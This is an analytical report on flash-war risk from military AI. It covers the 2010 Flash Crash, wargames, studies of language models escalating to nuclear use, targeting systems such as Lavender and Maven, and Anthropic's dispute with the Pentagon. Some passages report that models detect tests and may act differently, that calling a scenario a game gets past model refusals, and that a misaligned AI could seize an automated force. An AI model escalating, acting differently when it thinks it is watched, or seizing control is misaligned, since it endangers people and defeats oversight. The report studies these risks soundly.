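In Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado by mistake. The next day, another battery's radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the battery, destroying its radar without killing anyone. Scharre notes that a person had approved the shot at the Tornado, so human approval did not prevent that accident. But the crews could see that something was wrong and stop firing, and he thinks a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more friendly aircraft.

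### What happened in the Flash Crash

According to a joint report by the two US agencies that regulate securities and futures trading, the crash began in the market for the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the share prices of 500 large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, on a day when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company started an automated programme to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company set it to sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

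High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. They did not want to keep them, so they soon sold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume without bringing in new long-term buyers, and the selling programme responded by selling faster. Under its rule, for example, it would aim to sell 900 contracts in the minute after 10,000 changed hands, but 2,700 if fast traders had raised the volume to 30,000 by passing the same contracts around.

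By 2:45:28, buy orders for the E-mini had fallen to less than 1 percent of that morning's level. The exchange's computer then paused trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed the price stabilised and began to recover. But many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, people and programs made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

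In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before, including which account made it. They found that high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not change significantly as prices fell. These traders and the slower market makers, who also earn money by buying from sellers and selling to buyers, never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they would not have absorbed an order for 75,000.

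Slides presenting an early version of *The Flash Crash* state that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. They also cite a June 2010 survey in which over 80 percent of American retail financial advisers mainly blamed high-frequency trading and too much reliance on computers. The official report and the trading records are partly consistent with the advisers' view, because high-frequency traders' ordinary behaviour helped speed up the selling programme.

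This history does not quite match the Overview's account, in which algorithms amplified "ordinary market fluctuations". A person chose to start the selling programme, which made the largest change in any trader's daily E-mini position that year. But the crash is good evidence for the claim about interaction. The fast traders' programs had worked from Monday to Wednesday, and on Thursday they traded in much the same way in a market that could no longer absorb it.

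Someone may also have exploited the algorithms on purpose. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said his conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance of orders that contributed to the crash. Scharre calls this behavioural hacking, which means learning how a program reacts and then provoking it. A third country that wanted two rivals to fight could provoke their automated forces in the same way.

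### How markets differ from war

Every E-mini trade takes place on a single exchange, so one computer could pause the whole market. Individual American shares trade on many exchanges, and they kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. The number of exchanges may not explain the difference, but the episode suggests that a halt works best where everyone has to stop together. Enemy forces have no shared system that could make them all stop.

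The pause that stopped the fall of the E-mini was automatic, though people had set it up in advance. Regulators have since added similar *circuit breakers*, which halt trading in a share when its price moves too quickly. More than 1,000 of them went off on one day in August 2015. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes an equivalent for armed forces, whose AI systems would automatically do less once the intensity of a conflict passed a set threshold.

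Unlike a market halt, which applies to all traders equally, this kind of brake would restrain only the side that used it, just when that side was under the heaviest attack. An enemy that knew the threshold could deliberately escalate past it and then strike a weakened opponent. A cap on retaliation is less risky. If A limits its responses to 0.8 times the strength of each attack, it can still defend itself, and the violence dies down as long as B's responses are less than 1.25 times as strong as A's attacks.

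People would also struggle to use a cut-off switch well. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the first series of failures took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find one wrongly closed valve, and two hours and 20 minutes to find another that had stuck open. Military officers could switch everything off without understanding the fault, but this would leave their forces defenceless if the enemy's attack was real. They would have to weigh that risk against the risk of letting the fault continue, while the fighting went on.

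Stock exchanges also undid some of the damage by cancelling the afternoon's most extreme trades in 286 securities, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator. A government can't cancel a missile strike, but it can replace a drone or restore a computer from a backup, and accept an apology for either. Clashes that destroy only equipment may therefore be easier to end than those that kill people.

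Physical weapons are also slower than trades. Suppose people need five minutes to notice that something has gone wrong and order a halt, and that each side waits for the last attack to arrive before it responds:

| Attack | Time to arrive | Full rounds in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent across an ocean | 0.1 seconds | 1,500 |
| Drones 1 km apart, flying at 50 metres a second | 20 seconds | 7 |
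| Ship-launched missile over 150 km, at 250 metres a second | 10 minutes | None |
| Nuclear missile between continents | 30 minutes | None |

On these figures, a naval or nuclear war would leave people time to intervene. But a government that launches on warning gives up that time. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so two automated forces might commit both sides to a nuclear war before the first warhead landed.

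Secrecy makes a flash war harder to prevent than a flash crash. Traders hide their algorithms, but the exchange publishes prices and the quantities on offer in real time. It had also recorded every trade, so investigators could later reconstruct the crash second by second. In a war, each side would see only its own sensor data, which jamming or deception might corrupt. Altmann and Sauer add that rivals can't test beforehand how their systems will interact. They also call the market's safeguards imperfect because small crashes still happen regularly, even though regulators have had far more practice than any armed force will get.

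### Where a flash war is most likely

Cyber operations are the closest military parallel to a stock market. Attacks arrive almost instantly, software already does much of the defending, and the defender may not know who is attacking. In March 2016 Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would give machines lethal authority only where events move faster than people can react, and named cyber and electronic warfare as examples. He conceded that a less cautious rival might make this limit hard to keep.

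Even so, 1,500 rounds in five minutes is an upper limit set by network speed, not a realistic forecast. A serious cyberattack usually depends on a weakness in a particular target, which attackers may spend months finding. Once they have used it, the defender can often repair it. The two sides in an automated exchange could therefore run out of effective attacks quickly, unless AI systems learned to find new weaknesses during the fighting. The greatest danger would be an attack that spread into networks controlling missiles or nuclear forces, because the victim might respond with physical weapons.

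Rapid escalation could also plausibly start with drone swarms, missile defences or weapons against satellites. Their operators have little time to react and often have to assume that an approaching object is hostile. A land war is much less likely to escalate this quickly, because tanks take hours to advance, troops need fuel and food, and people would still have to supply an army even if all its firing were automated.

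A fast exchange between machines could also end before it spreads. Two swarms might destroy each other in a minute. People would then make the next decision, with nothing left in the area to fight with. The clash would become a wider war only if the automated systems also controlled other weapons or the people decided to continue. Evidence on how people react to losing machines is therefore important.

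### What people do in wargames

Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, used a wargame to study how autonomous systems might affect a conventional conflict. They report that the speed of these systems led to unintended escalation. They also think machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. For example, software may detect that a ship has changed course without recognising, as a person might, that it turned away to avoid a fight.

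The players also chose how autonomous to make their systems, and used those settings to show resolve. In a crisis, a government might automate conventional forces partly to frighten its opponent, as in the nuclear threats that Schwartz and Horowitz studied. That could make an accidental exchange more likely when tensions are already high.

RAND calls its study exploratory. A single game can show that an outcome is possible, but not how often it would happen or whether the same players with slower, crewed forces would have avoided it. People who design a game to study automation may also build in the chance of an automated accident. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* notes that most writing on AI and future war focuses on its dangers and neglects the advantages it might bring to bargaining. Better information about an enemy's strength, for example, could help both sides see that settling would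 be better than fighting.

Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Wargame of Drones*, made the kind of comparison that the RAND game lacked. He recruited 28 people with military experience for seven games, each played by a small team. The teams acted as American military planners during a dispute between two invented countries, Katunia and the American ally Dakastan. Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, and the team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned each team to be told either that the aircraft had a crew or that it was a drone, and kept everything else the same.

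Teams that lost a drone were more restrained. Lin-Greenberg argues that a government has less reason to destroy an enemy's air defences if no pilot is at risk, and that officials feel less anger when nobody has died. Real events fit this pattern. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack rather than an air strike. When North Korea shot down a crewed American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing all 31 people aboard, the United States mobilised large forces but did not attack.

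This finding is good news about uncrewed aircraft, but it has several limits. Seven games are too few for statistical tests, and the teams responded to a written scenario rather than a live opponent. *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?*, a 2019 Military Times article on the research, raises the question of whether Chinese or Russian officers would react the same way. It also reports that, when choosing between a crewed and an uncrewed bomber, some participants preferred the crewed one because risking lives showed commitment, and many teams asked to send both.

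In *Game of Drones*, an abstract for a talk on the same research, Lin-Greenberg also argued that drones make conflicts more frequent but less intense. Whether they raise or lower the overall risk of war depends on the size of each change. Suppose that ten clashes between crewed aircraft each have a 5 percent chance of leading to war, which gives a 40 percent chance of at least one war. If drones cut the chance per clash to 2 percent but cause 30 clashes, the total rises to 45 percent. Wars between machines may also be hard to end. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that, for political reasons, people will probably have to suffer and die before wars end.

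Lin-Greenberg's games have a more important limit as evidence about a flash war, which is that people made every decision about retaliation. They showed restraint because they understood that losing a drone does not kill a pilot. An automated system would treat the loss of a drone as minor only if its designers had programmed it to. If they had programmed it to respond to any attack on an aircraft, it would lack the restraint that makes drones safer.

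### Language models in simulated crises

Language models let researchers run many more games than they could with human players. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues did this in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, published in January 2024. They created eight fictional nations and had copies of the same model run all of them for 14 turns. In each turn, a nation could choose from 27 actions, from sending a message to launching a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the results. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and an early version of GPT-4 called GPT-4-Base. Each model played ten times from a neutral start, ten times after an invasion and ten times after a cyberattack.

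The researchers scored each action by severity: −2 for calming the situation, 0 for doing little, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for using nuclear weapons. These weights are judgements, and a different scale could change how the models compare. According to Stanford HAI, a research institute that summarised the study for policymakers, all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The neutral scenario included no invasion or cyberattack to provoke them.

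GPT-4-Base was the most violent and least predictable model. It was also the only one that had not undergone *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kinds of answers more likely. The ordinary GPT-4 is a similar model that did have this training, so the contrast suggests that a model's tendency to escalate depends partly on training. But the study can't fully separate that tendency from the effects of interaction, because when eight copies of one model start arming, each is responding to seven others that behave as it does.

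In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts, who played in teams, and to language models that simulated such teams. The models' choices broadly matched the experts', but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on which model the researchers used and how they set up the decision. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, although such traits would surely affect the choices of a real team.

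These systems are now obsolete. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games where two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models chose actions from a numbered ladder. The use of tactical nuclear weapons began at 450, an "Expanded Nuclear Campaign" was 725, a "Final Nuclear Warning" was 950, and a full strategic nuclear exchange was 1,000. The models could also make concessions. Only some games had a deadline.

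All three models readily threatened to use nuclear weapons. They used tactical nuclear weapons less often than they threatened to, though Payne still describes them as often willing to use them. Full nuclear war was rare. A losing model might reduce its violence, but none ever made even a symbolic concession. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than surrender, or that the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

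Payne's game sometimes raised a player's action at random, to imitate the accidents of a real crisis. Two of the full nuclear wars started this way. GPT-5.2 chose 950 in one case and 725 in the other, and the random change raised both to 1,000. It did not choose either war, but its own choices had taken it so far up the ladder that an accident could start one. A player who had stayed at 300 would have had much more room for error.

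*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) isolates the models' dispositions more carefully. Nine models play Alpha, a country competing with Beta for an invented resource called oranium. In each round, Alpha chooses a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 9 means publicly arming its nuclear weapons and 10 means launching them. The researchers fix the history up to the tenth round and change only the language of the game, so earlier choices can't explain a difference in that round. As the title suggests, the language of the question can affect the answer.

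However, only Alpha has nuclear weapons in this game, and it wins by using them to destroy Beta. A model that launches them may have worked out the rules, and its choice is weak evidence of what it would do against an opponent that could strike back. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers a wider range of choices, including arms control and whether to acquire nuclear weapons at all.

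### The limits of simulated crises

Small changes in a prompt can change a model's decisions, as the language experiment illustrates. In 2024 Shrivastava and colleagues repeatedly gave language models the same military crisis and found that the models' free-form answers often differed in substance. A model's average behaviour across 100 runs may therefore be a poor guide to the one answer it will give a commander in a real crisis. A defence ministry would also write its own instructions, and probably train its own version of a model, so results from a public chatbot may not apply to the ministry's system.

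Framing can even determine whether a model answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* reports that several models, Claude Sonnet most of all, refused when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. The game framing makes the experiment possible, but the models' willingness to play doesn't show that they would recommend a real attack. However, an officer could get past a refusal in the same way, by describing a real crisis as an exercise.

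The models also face no real consequences in a wargame, and they may be able to detect this. Much of the text they were trained on treats wargames as contests to win, and Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use. A model that identifies the scenario as a game might attack more freely, while one that identifies it as a safety test might hold back. Human players also know they are in a game, but professionals have some reason to behave as they would on duty, and researchers can compare their choices with those of past governments.

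Language models have rarely been compared with human players in the same war games. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that researchers must calibrate AI players before their games can offer more than anecdotes. One way would be to give models and experienced officials the same crises many times and measure where their choices differ, as Lamparth and colleagues began to do. Without that baseline, researchers can't easily tell whether a model that uses tactical nuclear weapons in half its games is unusually aggressive or whether the game pushes all players towards using them.

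Finally, none of these experiments with language models tests speed. The models take turns, and the game waits until each has finished. Even the deadlines in Payne's games limit the number of turns, not the time a model has to respond. The software that controls an air-defence battery or a drone swarm is also usually much narrower and faster than a language model. The experiments are therefore more relevant to the advice a president might receive over several hours than to a flash war, for which the RAND game and the Flash Crash are closer evidence.

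Armed forces could test how a model tends to behave by running it thousands of times against opponents with fixed behaviour. To study how systems interact, they could connect many of them in a fast simulation and add false signals, delays and sensor errors. But the outcome would depend on the enemy's software as well as their own, and the enemy has good reason to keep its software secret.

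## How far have armed forces handed decisions to AI since 2023?

### The Overview's battlefield examples

Hendrycks and colleagues cite a simulated dogfight, a drone attack in Libya and an Israeli drone swarm as evidence that armed forces were moving towards autonomy. All three happened before 2023, and each is weaker evidence than the Overview suggests.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the dogfights in August 2020. Programs from eight teams fought one another in a simulator, and the winner, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat a human F-16 pilot 5-0. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the AI outperformed "experienced F-16 pilots", but it faced only one. It also received exact data on its opponent's position, which real sensors do not supply, and it relied on head-on gun attacks that training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. In September 2023, DARPA and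 the US Air Force had AI fly a real, modified F-16 in mock dogfights against one flown by a human. Safety pilots were aboard but did not have to take over, and officials did not disclose which side won.

The evidence from Libya is a short passage in a March 2021 report by a UN panel of experts. The panel wrote that retreating forces had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones or by lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. This wording leaves open the possibility that only ordinary combat drones, which have remote pilots, were used. The panel added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that a Kargu-2 had done so in Libya or had killed anybody. The manufacturer said that an operator had to approve each attack. Hendrycks and colleagues call this the likely first use of a fully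 autonomous drone in battle, but even that hedged claim goes beyond the panel's evidence.

Israel used its drone swarm in combat in Gaza in May 2021. According to Israeli accounts that *New Scientist* summarised that June, soldiers used groups of small drones to search for militants and rocket launchers, which other weapons could then attack. This showed that drones could share a search in wartime. The accounts did not show that the swarm had chosen a person and attacked without approval.

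### Finding targets and recommending strikes

Since 2023, armed forces have delegated more to AI in the search for targets than in any other area. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that an AI system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war.

Israel used such systems on a far larger scale after the Hamas attack of October 2023. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published the testimony of six intelligence officers about the target-selection system Lavender. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said the army had checked a sample by hand, found the system right about 90 percent of the time, and then let officers treat its output almost as an order. One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that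 the target was a man.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli military disputes this account, describing Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and saying that analysts must examine each target independently. In both accounts officers approved the strikes, but the accounts differ on how much thought they gave to the approval.

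The main American system is Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to identify objects in drone video. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that Maven had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. Soldiers correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30 percent in snow. US Central Command also tried software that recommended weapons and the order of attack, but an official said it often did worse than human planners. Both results are nearly three years old, and the software has probably improved since.

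Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found in 2024 that an American army corps using Maven could do targeting work with about 20 people that had taken about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps's goal in exercises was to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If all 20 people did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. Many of those decisions would be to reject a target, but the exercise goal shows how a force can keep people in the loop and still leave them little time to think.

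The US military has since used such tools in a larger war. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the military's assurance that humans make the final decisions. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in July that the Pentagon had expanded its use of AI, including in Iran, without telling Congress or the public how it was using the technology (Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*). Outsiders cannot judge how much control humans had over these decisions without figures on how long they spent reviewing the AI's recommendations and how many they rejected.

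### Guiding a weapon after launch

In Ukraine, jamming has pushed both armies towards autonomy more than the speed of combat has. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by watching its video feed. The signal weakens as the drone descends, and enemy jammers near the target can cut it. In 2023 researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to electronic warfare.

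Engineers responded with *terminal guidance*. The pilot finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen, and software on the drone then tracks its image and steers the last few hundred metres, even if the link fails. The pilot still chooses the target, but once the link is gone, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian car drives up beside the target. Armies long ago accepted this limitation in missiles that home in on a target after launch, so the main change is that the technology is now cheap enough for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars.

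Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10-20 percent to 70-80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs fewer than two drones for each hit instead of almost seven. These figures don't come from controlled trials, and manufacturers have reasons to be optimistic, but an army short of pilots would find it hard to refuse even half that improvement.

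Armed forces can also counter jamming without autonomy. Russia, and later Ukraine, fielded drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot block, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, but its wide use shows that armed forces may choose to preserve human control when a technical fix allows it and works well enough.

AI guidance was still fairly rare on Ukraine's attack drones in 2025. The American-German company Auterion agreed to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits that year, enough for about 0.7 percent of the roughly 4.5 million small attack drones Kyiv planned to buy. Other companies supply similar software, so the total share of drones with AI guidance was higher, but most pilots still steered by hand.

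### Choosing whom to attack

Some weapons have chosen their own targets for decades. Ships' guns fire automatically at incoming missiles, and Israel's Harpy drone, from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Incoming missiles and radar signals are fairly distinctive, so these weapons make a much easier judgment than a machine that decides for itself whether a person with a rifle is a soldier, a hunter or somebody trying to surrender.

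A few reports suggest that armed forces in Ukraine have handed targeting decisions to drones. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drone had attacked Russian forces without human oversight, though only on a small scale. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. Both claims are some evidence, but Saker had a product to sell, and Ukrainian intelligence was describing an enemy's weapon after examining wreckage. Wreckage can show what the software was able to do, but not whether a person had approved the drone's last attack.

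The two largest military powers both plan to delegate more. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. According to later news reports, it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum ordered work on AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The *kill chain* is the sequence from finding a target to destroying it. The Pentagon also wants to connect sensors and commanders across all its forces, using AI to interpret the data. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that this strategy includes nuclear communications, and that in 2025 government auditors were still asking for a framework to guide investment and measure progress.

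Chinese military writers expect "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI gives the advantage to the side that understands and decides faster. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers in Xi'an said they had used a DeepSeek model to assess 10,000 simulated battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is almost no evidence of how much its officers would let such a system decide.

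### Anthropic's refusal

Fujimoto and Benz point out that private companies build the most capable AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. A company might therefore keep a human in the loop by refusing to sell its AI for uses without one. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, tried this in 2026.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The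 company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and wrote that fully autonomous ones might also prove critical. It objected to fully autonomous weapons because it considered current AI "simply not reliable enough" for them, and it offered to help the Pentagon improve that reliability. The dispute was therefore partly about whether to delegate decisions to AI before the technology was ready, the choice that worries Hendrycks and colleagues.

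On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Lin's findings, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

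Amodei refused on 26 February. His company said the Pentagon's latest wording "made virtually no progress" on either restriction, according to Fortune (2026). The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a risk. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, later wrote that the refusal was the "impetus" for the designation.

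Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reports that the Pentagon began working with OpenAI on an alternative while its talks with Anthropic were failing. The Pentagon and OpenAI reached an agreement on the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI also said it would not let its models direct autonomous weapons. But the contract wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows "all lawful purposes", and rules out having the models independently direct such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

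OpenAI's technical limits may matter more. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software and keeps some of its staff involved. This arrangement prevents one important use, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a model in a distant data centre, but it would not physically prevent a model from choosing targets before the drones took off. The Decoder reports that legal experts doubt how much OpenAI's promises mean without explicit exceptions in the contract, and that Amodei called the deal "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo. The Pentagon had also asked OpenAI for a special model with "minimal refusal rates", according to documents that The Intercept (2026) obtained, though the request does not show that OpenAI supplied one.

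By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. One of them obtained wording that calls for human oversight when AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously on a mission, according to an anonymous source quoted in the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*. So a supplier could still negotiate some limits if the Pentagon accepted them.

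### The court cases

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Lin struck down one designation, along with Trump's order. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that the company could not enforce its restrictions technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating after the ban and was discussing work with Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, which she thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

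On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restricted models might shut down unexpectedly and cause "important military operations to fail", as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but considered its motives irrelevant. According to the account of the opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company had no remote switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and the Pentagon would need new versions.

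Judge Karen Henderson disagreed, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would likewise have to accept the government's demands or be labelled a threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar government victories in three major cases since 2018.

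Anthropic kept its limits and estimates that it lost billions of dollars in business as a result, but its refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting advanced AI on broader terms. Such a limit lasts only if every capable supplier insists on it. If eight companies each had a 90 percent chance of refusing, and decided independently, there would still be a 57 percent chance that at least one would accept. Their decisions are not in fact independent, because each has seen what happened to Anthropic. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling exposes other companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

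This is good evidence that competition between suppliers weakens their restrictions. It is weaker evidence about rivalry between states, because the immediate pressure came from a customer who objected to a private company setting the terms. The dispute also does not show that the Pentagon was about to put Claude in charge of a weapon. Officials insisted on their right to decide, and a language model would be an odd choice for steering a small drone.

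### Rules on human judgment

American policy does not require a person to approve every attack. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer might meet this standard by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, and letting the weapon find individual vehicles by itself.

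The directive does require senior officials to review most new weapons that select their own targets, once before development and again before deployment, and engineers must test them under realistic conditions. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised defences that protect ships and bases from fast attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for urgent military need. A government that feared losing a war would probably find the need urgent, so the checks are weakest in the situation that most worries Hendrycks and colleagues.

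No treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons, though the ordinary laws of war apply to them. States have discussed them since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The UN secretary-general had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but the Geneva conference described earlier ended that November without a mandate to negotiate one.

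China has said that it supports a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. To count as unacceptable, a weapon has to meet several conditions at once, including that nobody can stop it after launch and that it kills indiscriminately. A drone that could be shut off after launch would fall outside the ban even if it chose its own human targets.

Verification would be difficult even with a better definition. A 1987 treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Software has no such physical signature, which adds to the inspection problems described earlier.

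### Which links hold

Of the six steps in the argument, rivalry has the clearest real-world support. The United States and China each plan for a war in which the other uses AI, and Russia and Ukraine have copied each other's drones within months.

Armed forces also face real pressure to delegate decisions to AI, but speed explains less of it than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. Jamming drove the work on autonomous guidance in Ukraine, and in Gaza the Israeli army wanted more targets than its analysts could produce. Bengio and colleagues' point about the cost of human checks fits Gaza better than the need to react within seconds does. Delegation is therefore likely in more kinds of war, including slow ones, but cheaper remedies, such as controlling drones by fibre-optic cable, can sometimes remove the pressure.

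Armed forces have partly handed decisions to AI. Machines find targets, recommend strikes and steer weapons in their last seconds of flight, while people still formally approve nearly all known attacks on human beings. That approval may involve very little scrutiny, as the testimony about Lavender suggests. Authority for machines to kill people without any approval remains rare or unproven, despite the Overview's examples.

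Errors have happened. Even in the sample that persuaded the Israeli army to trust Lavender, about one in ten results was wrong. These errors put the wrong people on a target list, whereas the flash-war argument concerns a machine that mistakes a harmless event for an attack and strikes back. No publicly known clash since 2023 has involved two automated forces escalating faster than people could intervene. The war in Ukraine, where both sides use the most autonomy, is a poor test of that danger because the two sides are already at war, so a drone's mistake could not start one between them.

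## Would handing military decisions to AI mean losing control for good?

The "Automated Warfare" story ends with two devastated countries, neither of them ruled by machines. Survivors could switch off any remaining automated systems, and would have good reason to. A flash war could therefore kill a huge number of people without causing a lasting loss of control.

Hendrycks's earlier paper on natural selection describes almost the same gamble as the Overview but goes further, concluding that the winner of the race would be "the AIs themselves" rather than the American or Chinese government. Delegation alone does not lead to this result, because an army that lets software decide when to fire can usually take the decision back by changing the software or switching it off. Control is lost for good only if something prevents the army from doing so.

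Handing military decisions to AI could lead to a permanent loss of control in three main ways. A state might depend on AI so heavily that withdrawing it would invite an attack. Competition among armed forces might spread systems that are hard to remove. An intruder, a coup leader or a misaligned AI system might also seize an automated force and turn it against the people who are supposed to command it.

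Experts disagree about whether a loss of control has to be permanent to count as one. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require permanence, while the International AI Safety Report refers to situations with no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues propose measuring severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) separately from persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). They leave gradual human disempowerment out of their scale because they consider it too uncertain, but persistence is still a useful measure for it, since control can be recoverable in principle and still become harder to recover every year.

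### Dependence

An army can become dependent on AI systems even if those systems obey every order. This happens if AI gives the army a real advantage, the people who used to do the work leave, and rivals would exploit the army's weakness while it trained replacements.

American forces already use AI on a large scale. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools, had reached 1.5 million users by August, according to *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026). *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes AI as central to American warfighting. In the Iran campaign, US Central Command used Claude through Maven to help produce about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But heavy use doesn't necessarily mean dependence, since most of the 1.5 million users could probably go back to writing their own reports at short notice.

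Targeting would be harder to hand back to people. As described earlier, an American army corps using Maven needed about 20 people for work that had once taken about 2,000. Suppose an army with 2,000 people trained in the old method stops training new ones, and 10 percent of those remaining leave each year. After 20 years, only about 240 would be left. If its schools could train 200 a year, rebuilding the full staff would take almost nine years, even if nobody else left.

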